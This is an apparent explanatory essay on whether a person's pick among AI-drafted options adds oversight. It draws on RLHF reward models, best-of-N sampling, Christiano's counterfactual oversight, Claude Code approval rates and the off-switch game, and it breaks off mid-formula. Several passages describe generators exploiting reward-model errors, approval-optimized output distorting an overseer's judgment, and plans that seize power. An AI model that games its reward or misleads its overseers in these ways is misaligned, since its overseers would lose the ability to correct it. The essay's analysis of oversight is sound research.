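# When choosing among AI proposals already optimized for approval still adds human oversight

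## How a person comes to choose among proposals trained on approval

In many uses of AI, a system drafts several versions of a letter, a plan or a piece of code, and a person picks one. The system is the *proposer*, the person is the *chooser*, and the options on the screen are the *menu*. The large commercial proposers are *approval-trained*, meaning that their developers have tuned them on records of what people chose or rated highly, so that they produce what people will probably approve. If the proposer can already predict the pick, asking for it may change little, and a chooser who sees only drafts made to please may not notice a bad one. How much the pick still adds depends on what the training did and did not build into the proposer.

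### Training on comparisons

The standard method for training a model on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe from a statistician's point of view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers written by people. Demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the next stage collects comparisons.

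One example in the survey comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the answer naming Ramaphosa. From many such records developers fit a *reward model*, usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, a score r for how well people would like an answer. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, ties scores to choices:

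P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give even odds. If A scores one point higher, it has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt changes none of the predictions, so Liu and colleagues advise interpreting only a reward model's rankings. A comparison between two answers also doesn't record whether a person would reject both. A model fitted only to such comparisons therefore has no score below which an answer is unacceptable, and it can rank four letters for a person to choose from even when all four are bad.

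In the last stage, developers train the generator against the reward model. An algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers and subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Because the reward model is imperfect, training on the score alone can lead the generator to exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of writing better answers.

AI developers still use human comparisons in 2026, alongside other kinds of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks crowd workers do to help improve the company's models. Google (2026) lists human-preference data as part of the later training of its Gemini models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is less specific. It states that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless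 they opt out.

### From many drafts to a short menu

A system can also use the reward model after training. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define best-of-N sampling as drawing N candidate answers and returning the one with the highest predicted reward. To make a menu, a system can keep the top few. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each further draft takes as much computation as the last but improves the result less. Systems can also filter for variety. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes how AlphaCode, an early program-writing system, sampled many programs, filtered and grouped them by how they behaved when run, and submitted a small set.

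*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that, on a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N first rose and then fell as the number of drafts grew. The more drafts there are to search, the more likely the winner is to be one that the reward model overrates. Sriraman and Block prove that, under mild conditions on both models, well-tuned best-of-N does as well as any method can at winning pairwise comparisons. The two results are compatible, since the first concerns correct answers and the second concerns preferred ones. Still, the drafts at the top of a long ranking may have got there partly through the same scoring error, and a person who sees only those has no other drafts to compare them with.

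A system can rank proposals by one person's tastes. Few people supply enough comparisons to train a reward model from scratch, so the methods reviewed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) represent each user as a point in a shared space of tastes and locate that point from a few choices. In the simplest use of the result, described in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), a general model writes several candidates and the person's own reward model selects among them. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests such rankers on 64 drafts at a time, including one that needs only a profile of the user and no labelled comparisons.

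*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such scores predict an individual's preferences. For each of 2,830 questions, a model wrote one answer that met the particular user's criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators gave both kinds an average of at least 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but the answers that avoided the user's criteria averaged below 1.5 on those criteria. The best reward model identified the answer that met the criteria 75.94% of the time in its best subject area, where guessing would give 50%. By default the models did not see the user's profile, so the figure shows how well general approval predicts one person's taste. An assistant with a long record of someone's choices could well do better. Still, the reward model's errors give a first idea of the *residual*, the part of an option's value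 to the chooser that the proposer cannot predict.

### The head teacher's four letters

Suppose a head teacher has to tell parents that her school will close. Her AI assistant, which has learned from her past choices among drafts, writes 64 letters, scores them and shows her four.

- Letter A is plain and practical, with dates, buses and a number to call.
- Letter B is warm, and calls the closure a death in the family.
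- Letter C defends the decision at some length. The assistant ranks it highest.
- Letter D gives the most detail about new school places, and tells parents that they must accept whatever place the council offers. In the example, that misstates the law.

The assistant has no information that a family at the school was bereaved last week, or that the head teacher has changed her mind about the closure. When she made the choices the assistant was trained on, she thought the closure was sensible and liked letters that argued for it. She now thinks it is a mistake, and although she will announce it, she does not want to defend it.

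She can do four things with the menu. She can pick one of the four letters, and the result can then be no better than the best of them. She can edit one, which takes some work but lets her produce a letter the assistant never showed her. She can refuse them all, and the outcome then depends on the *fallback*, meaning whatever happens next. She might write the letter herself that evening, or the parents might hear the news from a local paper. Or she can ask for more drafts. If she explains why and mentions the bereaved family, she gives the assistant a fact it lacked, and the next menu may need less correction.

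### An agent that acts on predicted approval

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Paul Christiano, later a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed a machine that chooses its actions by predicting a person's approval. He calls the person Hugh and the machine Arthur. For every available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh normally doesn't rate anything. Because the ratings are hypothetical, one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can think for hours about a choice that Arthur makes in a second.

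This limits the quality of Arthur's actions. He acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so whichever of them has weaker judgment sets the limit. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that are actually good.

In one of Christiano's examples, which bears directly on the live choice, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur crosses despite the risk of disaster. Christiano suggests that Hugh could give low ratings to risks taken in ignorance or penalize needless caution only slightly, and thinks he should probably do both. If turning back always received 0.995, for example, Arthur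 would turn back.

Either repair makes Arthur careful, but he still has to ask Hugh whether the bridge will hold. Christiano recommends that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even when Arthur correctly knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur will also ask when he only believes he knows. In a later restatement, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that to judge an AI's action well enough, a person needs to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more". In the bridge case, however, the person knows more than the AI. Christiano also acknowledges in that post that asking carries a risk, because a system that optimizes its actions for approval may distort the judgment of whoever looks at them.

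### The human in the counterfactual loop

*Human in counterfactual loop*, another of Christiano's posts, makes the matter measurable. People usually distinguish systems that run alone, systems that do what a person tells them, and systems that a person watches and can override. Christiano adds a fourth arrangement. Each time the system needs a human decision, it flips a heavily biased coin, with, for example, a 0.001% chance of heads. If the coin lands heads, the system sends a person the relevant context and collects an answer, which may come long after the event. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction.

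Occasionally consulting the overseer gives the predictor a real judgment to predict, supplies training data, and keeps the overseer in practice. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* connects the scheme to ordinary machine learning, since it amounts to labelling a random sample of live decisions and continuing to train on them. The system cannot tell in advance which decisions will be sampled, so the cases it learns from cannot differ noticeably from the cases it handles alone.

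Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a scheme related to Christiano's. It used to ask users before running most commands. In the setting described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier makes those decisions, and the agent returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Repeated blocks therefore determine when a person is consulted, whereas Christiano would decide at random. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic acknowledges that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

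Suppose the head teacher's assistant works this way but consults her more often, on about one letter in a hundred, chosen at random. It follows her answer on those, and otherwise sends the letter it predicts she would have picked. What has she lost, compared with choosing every time?

The average value of asking her about a letter is the share of letters on which her choice would differ from the predicted one, multiplied by the average improvement when it does. Asking her about one letter in a hundred saves 99% of her time but loses 99% of that value. If she would differ on 20 letters in every 100, about 19.8 of those differences go undiscovered. The average improvement could also be negative. Christiano's predictor forecasts a patient judgment, and she may choose worse at the end of a long day than a good forecast of her considered view would. He thinks that with a strong enough predictor,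 the counterfactual human may be better than the real one.

Christiano writes that with a strong predictor, any failure of the system is either a failure of the predictor or one that human oversight would also have let through. If letter D goes out because the head teacher would have missed the legal error too, the coin made no difference. If letter C goes out because the assistant did not know she had changed her mind, the coin kept her from getting the letter she wanted. Christiano expects predictions to keep up with a changing world, but he assumes "that the predictor knows about the changes".

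### What the live choice might add

There are four candidates for what the head teacher loses on the other ninety-nine letters.

*Recognition* is the ability to tell which of several strong drafts is best by seeing them side by side. She may know at once that letter A is right, even though she could not have described it beforehand and no record of her choices singles it out. *Private knowledge* is whatever she knows about the situation that the assistant does not, and it lets her rule out letter B. *Preference change* is the change in what she wants since the training data were collected, and it counts against letter C. The *veto* is her power to stop a rare bad option such as letter D, if she spots the error. A skeptic will answer that a good enough predictor accounts for all four and makes her choice redundant, which is more plausible for some of them than for others. A better model of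 her taste might well find letter A, but even unlimited data about her past choices would not include the fact that there was a funeral last week.

Whether a person's choice among proposals improves the result is a separate question from whether it checks the system. Suppose an AI assistant drafts four letters to parents for a head teacher, and all four contain the same false sentence about school places. She picks the best-written one and adds a kind opening line. The parents get a better letter than the assistant would have sent by itself, but they all get the error too, so her choice didn't check the assistant. Now suppose she reads every letter closely for a year in which the assistant makes no serious mistake. Her reading doesn't improve the average letter, but she would have stopped a bad one.

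The two claims need different measurements. To test whether her choices improve the result, one compares the average value of the letters she picks with that of the letters the assistant would have sent. To test whether she acts as a check, one measures the *catch rate*, the share of bad options she refuses, which requires options already known to be bad. The approval rate can't replace either measurement. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The company suspects that many users click through the permission requests by reflex, and the gap between the two figures fits that suspicion. But most of those commands were probably harmless, and careful readers would have approved nearly all of them too.

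## The argument that the live choice adds nothing

A skeptic who thinks the head teacher's pick adds nothing relies on three premises.

- The *prediction premise* is that the proposer can predict what the chooser approves of.
- The *menu premise* is that the proposer shows only options near the top of that prediction.
- The *standard premise* is that the chooser judges now by the same standard as when the training data were collected.

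It follows that her pick is redundant, since the assistant could have sent its top-ranked letter and saved her the reading. The pick also repeats any error in her standard. If she wrongly believes that parents want reassurance more than bus times, the assistant will have learned that belief from her past choices and will rank reassuring letters highest. She will then pick the most reassuring one.

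Either conclusion can be true without the other. If her standard is sound, the pick may be redundant and do no harm. Or she may choose between two reassuring letters for a reason no model could have predicted, and the parents still don't get the bus times. Evidence that people's picks are hard to predict therefore counts against redundancy, but it doesn't show that the choice avoids repeating the error.

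The live choice can add only as much value as the assistant's prediction errors allow. Suppose the assistant's predicted score for each letter on the menu differs from the letter's real value to her by at most ε. Her favorite then beats the top-ranked letter by at most 2ε, because the assistant can underrate her favorite by at most ε and overrate the top-ranked letter by at most ε. If the predictions have no errors, she gains nothing by choosing for herself, and if they are off by at most half a point on a ten-point scale, she gains at most one point.

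Unless the predictions are nearly perfect, though, the menu premise weakens the argument that her choice is redundant. Letters near the top of the ranking have nearly equal predicted scores, so her preference among them depends mostly on the residual, the part of her judgment that the predictions miss. A reward model might predict most of her choices among random drafts and still do little better than guessing among four drafts with similar scores.

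### Counting selection in bits

Another version of the argument compares how much of the selecting the person and the system each do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a measure for this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Count all the possible outcomes, then count those at least as good as the one achieved:

bits = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

Picking from the best half of the possibilities takes one bit, picking from the best quarter takes two, and each further halving adds another. Picking the best of 4 draft letters therefore takes 2 bits, and picking the best of a million takes about 20, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. If the assistant narrows a million drafts to four, it supplies about 18 of those bits, and the head teacher supplies the other 2 by choosing one of the four.

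The imbalance grows with the difficulty of the task. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post by Raemon, paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth about asking an AI for plans to cure cancer. The space of possible plans is so large that almost none of them work, and Wentworth expects most of the ones that do to involve seizing power in ways that harm people. He thinks many people instead imagine getting 100 plans, perhaps half of them reasonable, and throwing out the bad ones. The hard part is finding a good plan, and someone who picks the best of 100 has contributed less than 7 bits to that search.

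This is a fair account of who does the searching, but it doesn't settle who decides what matters. Bits measure how rare an outcome is, which is different from how important it is. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If nobody knows which way it is set, forcing it into the right position takes a single bit.

The head teacher's letter may also defend the closure or not, and may compare it to a death or not. If the four letters cover all four combinations, she decides both questions with her 2 bits. The assistant may have used its 18 bits on grammar, length and the order of paragraphs. She may be glad of that work, but it doesn't determine whether a joke or a metaphor will hurt a family whose bereavement the assistant has no record of.

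She can use her 2 bits only on features that vary across the menu. If all four letters defend the closure, she can choose only the tone of the defense. But she can choose more than once. *Selection vs Control* (2019) points out that a filter that accepts some options and rejects others has limited power because it runs only once, while natural selection is powerful because it repeats. If she picked one of four drafts, received four variations on it and picked again, ten rounds could supply up to 20 bits, as many as finding the best of a million.

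A pick from four options conveys 2 bits only if the assistant had no idea what she would choose. If it gave letter C a 70% chance and each of the others 10%, her pick would convey about 1.4 bits on average. With 97% for C and 1% for each of the others, the average falls to about a quarter of a bit, and if the assistant is certain of her choice, the pick conveys nothing. This restates redundancy in terms of information theory. But someone who picked letters at random would convey the full 2 bits, so a pick can be surprising without being useful.

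### How many bits human judgment can supply

Raemon's post led to a debate about whether human judgment could ever supply enough bits to find good plans in a very large space. Optimists doubted that it matters much whether one plan in a hundred is good or one in ten billion, since finding a good one takes about 7 bits in the first case and 33 in the second. Developers can train a model to imitate a person's judgments and then search for plans that the model rates highly, so nobody has to read billions of them. People can also give useful feedback before any plan is good. Researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. A person can also mark which part of a plan is wrong. The main defender of this view thought a hard task would need far more than 33 bits, probably between 1,000 and 100,000, but expected the obstacles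 to be cost and engineering.

Opponents started from the time it takes to judge a single plan. If evaluating a plan properly takes ten hours and one plan in 100 million is good, a person would have to read for about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, to expect to find one. They conceded that rankings help, but doubted that they help enough. They also denied that being able to recognize an answer generally makes it possible to find one. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns a text into a short code. A computer can instantly check whether a given text produces a given code, but working backwards from the code to a text can be practically impossible.

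Another objection concerned the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly passes one bad plan in 128, and only one plan in a million is good, about 7,800 bad plans pass for every good one. That judge can supply only about 7 bits, and searching harder mainly turns up more plans that fool the judge. The optimists answered that people can check twice and combine sources of information. Two independent checks, each with that error rate, would pass only one bad plan in about 16,000, which doubles the limit to 14 bits. Their opponents replied that real checks are seldom independent, and that a second check adds nothing if it misses the same flaws as the first.

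The optimists essentially propose approval training, and the head teacher's live pick is then a second check on the output. How much it adds depends less on the 2 bits of information it carries than on whether she and the reward model make different mistakes. If the reward model has copied her standard and she still judges by it, they share the mistakes that come from the standard itself. She can still catch mistakes where the reward model has failed to copy her standard, provided drafts written to win her approval don't mislead her.

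### How well models predict individual choices

The prediction premise can be tested. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano expects prediction errors to be rare for an AI that understands people very well. The evidence on existing systems is mixed, and their accuracy depends a good deal on what they are predicting.

Image generation offers the closest parallel to a menu of drafts. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app in which people typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one. The researchers used more than half a million of these choices to train PickScore, which scores how well an image suits a prompt. PickScore predicted 500 choices involving new prompts with 70.5% accuracy, counting some ties as half right. Friends and colleagues of the researchers achieved 68.0%, and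 random guessing 56.8%.

PickScore predicted users' choices better than human annotators did, but this supports the redundancy argument less than it seems to, because the annotators were strangers to the users. As Kirstain and colleagues stress, the users had an idea for an image that they had often only partly described in the prompt, and the annotators didn't know that idea. PickScore didn't know it either. The result suggests that a model could replace a stranger who picks on the user's behalf. It is much weaker evidence that a model could replace the user, because the user's choices were the standard of correctness and PickScore got more than a quarter of them wrong.

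PickScore also gives an image the same score for every user. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a record of a user's own choices improves prediction. They took 631 users from the same dataset and held back 50 choices from each. Their model rates every image on 50 visual dimensions, estimates from a user's other choices how much weight that user gives each dimension, and adds up the weighted ratings. It predicted 69.5% of the held-back choices with one set of weights for everyone and about 77% with personal weights. Adding more dimensions did not improve the predictions further.

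Personalization has done less well on text. Ma and colleagues also tested five personalized reward models on their benchmark, where the answers are all good and differ mainly in how well they suit a particular user. These models scored between 49% and 68% depending on the subject, well below the best general model. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage, because the benchmark has only one question per user and some of the methods were designed to learn from several. Also, no user chose between the answers.

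Surveys let researchers compare a model's predictions with people's own consistency. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, took a personality test and played games for money, then repeated these measures two weeks later. The researchers then had a language model answer as each person would, without giving it the answers it had to predict. The 2026 revision uses Claude Opus 5.5.

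On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time. The model did barely better, at 60.4%, when given only people's demographic details. With the interviews and other survey answers it reached 72.8%, and a smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. The participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. On attitudes of this kind, the best simulations come fairly close to people's own consistency.

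The largest of the 2025 studies, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), was much less encouraging. It tested "digital twins", language models that each receive one person's answers to more than 500 questions. An earlier study of the same participants had reported accuracy equal to 88% of people's own consistency. Peng and colleagues invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, relative to the range of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, a model with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at only 0.20 on average.

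The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a survey after giving the model other answers from the same survey, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. The revised version of Park and colleagues' study also used a newer model. In that version, simulations with full information agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, so they had captured something individual. An assistant that drafts letters may face both situations, since many letters may closely resemble earlier ones while others may deal with something new, such as a school's closure.

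Data is becoming less of an obstacle. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) built twins from an existing panel survey of the German population and reports accuracy roughly comparable to that of twins built from interviews conducted for the purpose. It suggests that a company could build twins from customer records it already holds, though it warns that its survey questions are not directly comparable to consumer choices.

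None of these tests used a menu that a system had already optimized for the person choosing, so the figures probably make the prediction premise look stronger than it is. Much of a model's accuracy comes from predicting what people in general will like or say, and a proposer has already applied that information by discarding the drafts that most people would dislike. The model then has to predict how one person will choose among drafts that are all good by general standards, which is where models are least accurate.

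### Which wrong predictions carry information

When a model mispredicts which draft a person will pick, it may have lacked a fact or misjudged the person's taste, or the person may have been nearly indifferent and would have picked the other draft a minute later. Asking people improves the result only if some of the mispredictions come from missing facts or misjudged taste.

Asking people the same question twice helps to tell these apart. Suppose the head teacher is torn between two letters and picks A 80% of the time, at random. She will repeat her own earlier pick 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always predicts A will be right 80% of the time. A model that fully knew her leanings would therefore match her picks at least as often as she repeats them, and often more. In the survey test by Park and colleagues, even the trained model fell 4.3 percentage points short of people's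 consistency. Unless participants had remembered and repeated their earlier answers, the models were missing stable views, and the 4.3-point gap probably understates how many.

Park and colleagues also estimate what the correlation between simulated and real answers would be without random variation in either. If chance explained every discrepancy, this corrected correlation would be 1. For the simulations with full information, it was 0.74 on questions with ordered answers and 0.82 on yes-or-no questions. A correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the stable differences between people unpredicted.

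The clearest case is the games played for money. In one, a participant decides how much of a sum to share with somebody else. People's choices in these games correlated at 0.90 with their own choices two weeks later, but the simulations' choices correlated with people's choices at only 0.45 to 0.57. Interviews and surveys did not help, and on average the simulations were no closer than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show what people say they value but not how they act when something is at stake. An assistant trained on someone's actual choices has better evidence than an interview, so it might do better, at least while the choices remain similar.

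Even a perfectly consistent person can be hard to predict from a limited record. Bai and colleagues created five artificial users who chose between images by a fixed formula with no randomness. After learning from 100 choices, the model predicted about 90% of new ones. All the remaining mistakes concerned real differences in preference. Among the 631 real users, the choices that were correctly predicted only with personal weights would have looked like noise to anyone who had only the shared weights. This also supports part of the skeptic's case, since a longer record and a better model can predict some of the choices that current models miss.

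Consistency is an imperfect sign of information, however. A chooser who always takes the letter at the top of the screen is consistent, but her picks carry no information about the letters. If she instead picks letter B on Monday and rejects it on Thursday, she looks inconsistent, but she may have heard about the bereavement on Wednesday. A two-week retest counts both informed changes of mind and random variation as inconsistency. Some of the 20.5% of survey answers that changed may therefore be evidence against the standard premise.

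### What would make the menu and standard premises fail

The menu premise fails if anything besides the predicted score affects which drafts the chooser sees. A system could include a draft from a different model, one chosen because it differs from the others, or one picked at random from further down the ranking. The premise also fails if she can edit a draft or ask for one with a different aim. The extra options help her only if at least one is better than the top-ranked draft and she can tell that it is.

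The standard premise fails if she judges differently than she did when her choices were recorded. She may have learned something or changed her mind, or she may notice a feature when comparing two drafts that did not vary in any of her earlier comparisons. But for her live choice to help, the new standard also has to be a better guide than the old one. A head teacher who reads the letters at eleven at night and only wants to finish is also using a different standard, but probably a worse one.

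Both premises usually have to fail together for her to escape a repeated error by picking from the menu. If she has turned against the closure but the assistant shows her only the top four letters by her old standard, all four may defend it. She can see what is wrong with them but has no better letter to pick. If the menu is varied but she still thinks parents mainly want reassurance, she will pass over the letter with the bus times.

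## How much a choice among several options can gain

The head teacher's pick can beat her assistant's top-ranked letter by at most twice the assistant's largest prediction error. The average gain is usually much smaller, and a simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose the assistant shows her k drafts with about the same predicted score. The real value of each draft to her is the predicted part plus a residual, which is positive for some drafts, negative for others and zero on average. She forms an impression of each draft and picks the one that impresses her most. Her expected gain over simply taking the assistant's favorite is

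gain = r × s × √(1 − c) × m(k)

- s is the standard deviation of the residual, a measure of its typical size. If s is 1 on a ten-point scale, about two-thirds of drafts are worth within one point of their predicted score.
- r is her recognition, the correlation between her impressions and the real differences in value. At 1 she always finds the best draft, and at 0 she might as well pick at random.
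- c is the correlation between the residuals of different drafts on the menu. It is high when the drafts share the same hidden strengths and flaws.
- m(k) is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

The formula comes from splitting each residual into a part that all the drafts share and a part unique to each draft. She can't gain anything from the shared part, because she gets it whichever draft she picks. The unique parts have a standard deviation of s√(1 − c). If she saw them perfectly, she would pick the largest, which on average lies m(k) standard deviations above the mean. Her impressions are imperfect, so a draft that seems to her one standard deviation above the mean is on average only r standard deviations above it. Multiplying s√(1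 − c), m(k) and r gives the gain.

With s = 1 and r = 0.5, her expected gain in points is:

| Drafts on the menu | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

She gains less from choosing among a hundred closely similar drafts than among four unrelated ones, and a system that keeps only its highest-scoring drafts tends to keep near-duplicates. Judging drafts more accurately also helps her more than having more of them. If she could judge four unrelated drafts perfectly, her gain would double to 1.03, while going from four drafts to ten without judging them any better would raise it by only 50%.

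Because the factors multiply, the gain is zero if any one of them is zero. If the assistant predicts her perfectly, s is 0. If the drafts differ only in ways she doesn't care about, c is 1, which makes its factor 0. If she can't tell which draft is better, r is 0, and if she sees only one draft and has to take it, m(k) is 0. Recognition can also be negative. A chooser who tends to prefer worse drafts, with r = −0.2, loses about 0.2 points when choosing among four unrelated drafts.

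### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the residuals follow a normal distribution, that every pair of drafts is equally correlated, that reading takes no time or effort, and that r stays the same however many drafts she reads. The last assumption is doubtful. If reading ten letters instead of four tires her enough to lower r from 0.5 to 0.3, her gain falls from 0.51 to 0.46 despite the extra work.

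These gains also depend on the options having equal predicted scores. Suppose she has two unrelated letters, and the assistant correctly expects one to be a point better before the residuals are added. With perfect recognition, her gain falls from 0.56 to 0.20. With r = 0.5, it falls from 0.28 to 0.03, even if she weights the assistant's ranking correctly. If she instead ignores the ranking and goes only by her impression of what the assistant missed, she loses 0.22 points on average.

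The formula also doesn't cover errors that affect the whole menu. If a long search has filled the menu with overrated drafts, their residuals are negative on average. She can pick the least overrated draft, but her choice won't make up for the loss they all share.

### The best menu is also the best question

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, consider a recommender system that is uncertain what a user wants and shows her a set of products. They define the set's *expected utility of selection* as the average value of the product she will pick, taken over everything she might want. If she always picks what is best for her, this is the expected value of whichever product in the set is best for her. If the set has only one product, it is that product's ordinary expected value.

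Suppose the assistant estimates a 70% chance that the head teacher wants to defend the closure. It has her usual letter C, a reworded version of C, and the plain letter A.

| Letter | Value if she wants to defend the closure | Value if she doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 2 | 6.2 |
| C, reworded | 7.8 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| A | 4 | 9 | 5.5 |

The two letters with the highest expected values are C and its rewording. But she prefers C to the rewording whatever she wants, so a menu of those two is worth 6.2, the same as C alone. A menu of C and A, the letter the assistant ranks last, is worth 8.3, because she takes C in the first case and A in the second.

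A system should automatically show the top-ranked options only to a chooser who picks at random. Her expected result is the average of the options' expected values, which is 6.1 for C and its rewording but 5.85 for C and A. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) point out in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* that a system that shows the top k options implicitly assumes that the user's pick is unrelated to what she wants.

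A menu is also a question, since the user's pick tells the system something about her. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that showing good options does not conflict with asking an informative question if the user picks without error, at least when the system looks only one question ahead. In the example, her pick between C and A reveals whether she wants to defend the closure, so the assistant can choose the right kind of letter next time and expect a value of 8.3. If she picks between C and its rewording instead, the assistant learns nothing and the next letter is again worth 6.2.

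The proof starts from any question with k possible answers and builds a menu of the options the system would recommend after each answer. A user facing this menu can always take the option her answer would have led to, and she may prefer another one. The menu is therefore worth at least as much as the question, so no question can beat the best menu. Good menus are also quick to find. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports a test with 506 products in which an exact search took two weeks for the best question and two days for the best menu. A method that builds the menu one product at a time, with guaranteed near-optimal results, took less than a second.

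### When the chooser makes mistakes

Real users don't always pick what is best for them. One error model in the 2020 paper is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model used in reward training, extended to longer menus. In this model, users make frequent mistakes between options of similar value but rarely make large ones, so the average loss has an upper limit. With two options, the average loss is greatest when they differ by about 1.28 points on the model's scale. The user then picks the worse one 22% of the time and loses 0.28 points on average. With four options, the maximum average loss is about 0.60 points.

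With four unrelated drafts and s = 1 on that scale, a perfect chooser gains 1.03 points, so a chooser who makes this kind of mistake still gains at least 0.43. If s is only 0.5, the perfect chooser gains 0.51, and the ceiling no longer guarantees any gain. Small residuals are to be expected if the assistant already predicts her well. The result also depends on worse mistakes being rarer, so it does not apply to a head teacher who reliably prefers an elegant letter with a false sentence to a clumsy letter without one.

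Adding another draft never hurts if the chooser always picks the best one, though each addition helps less than the last. But if she makes mistakes, adding a poor draft can lower the expected quality of her choice, because she will sometimes pick it.

Making the drafts more varied may cause mistakes, because a draft far from what someone has in mind is harder to judge. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models an assistant that proposes changes to a user's current draft. The user is more likely to accept a proposal that adds value and less likely to accept one that is far from the current draft. In one example, the value gained equals the distance, and the difficulty of judging the proposal subtracts half the square of the distance. At a distance of 2 the two cancel, and the user is as likely to accept as to reject. But the assistant learns most about how well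 the user copes with distant proposals from those at a distance of about 3, which the user accepts only about 17% of the time.

Here the best recommendation differs from the best question. This doesn't contradict Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem, because the assistant is learning what the user can judge as well as what she wants, and because the errors depend on how unfamiliar the proposal is. Zhu and colleagues tested their method only in simulations, so the size of the effect in people is unknown. In the gain formula, variety lowers c but may also lower r. Going from c = 0.9 to c = 0 multiplies the gain by about 3.2, so the more varied menu is better unless her recognition (r) drops from 0.5 to below 0.16.

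### The off-switch game

Sometimes the only options are to accept or refuse a single proposal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyze this case in *The Off-Switch Game*. A machine is considering an action but doesn't know exactly how much the action is worth to a human, a value called U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. Switching off is worth 0. The machine's only goal is to benefit the human.

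If it doesn't wait, the best it can do is act when the expected value of U is positive and switch off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). A human who knows U and never makes mistakes allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The value of deferring to her is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from deferring to the human is the expected utility of a two-option menu minus that of the option with the higher expected utility. The second option is to do nothing, which has a known value. The gain is never negative. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the gain is 0.08 points. With a standard deviation of 2 it is 0.40, because the action is much more likely to be harmful. The gain shrinks toward zero as the standard deviation does, because a machine that is certain of U learns nothing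 from the human's decision.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allow for a human who errs. For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the value of deferring becomes

σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

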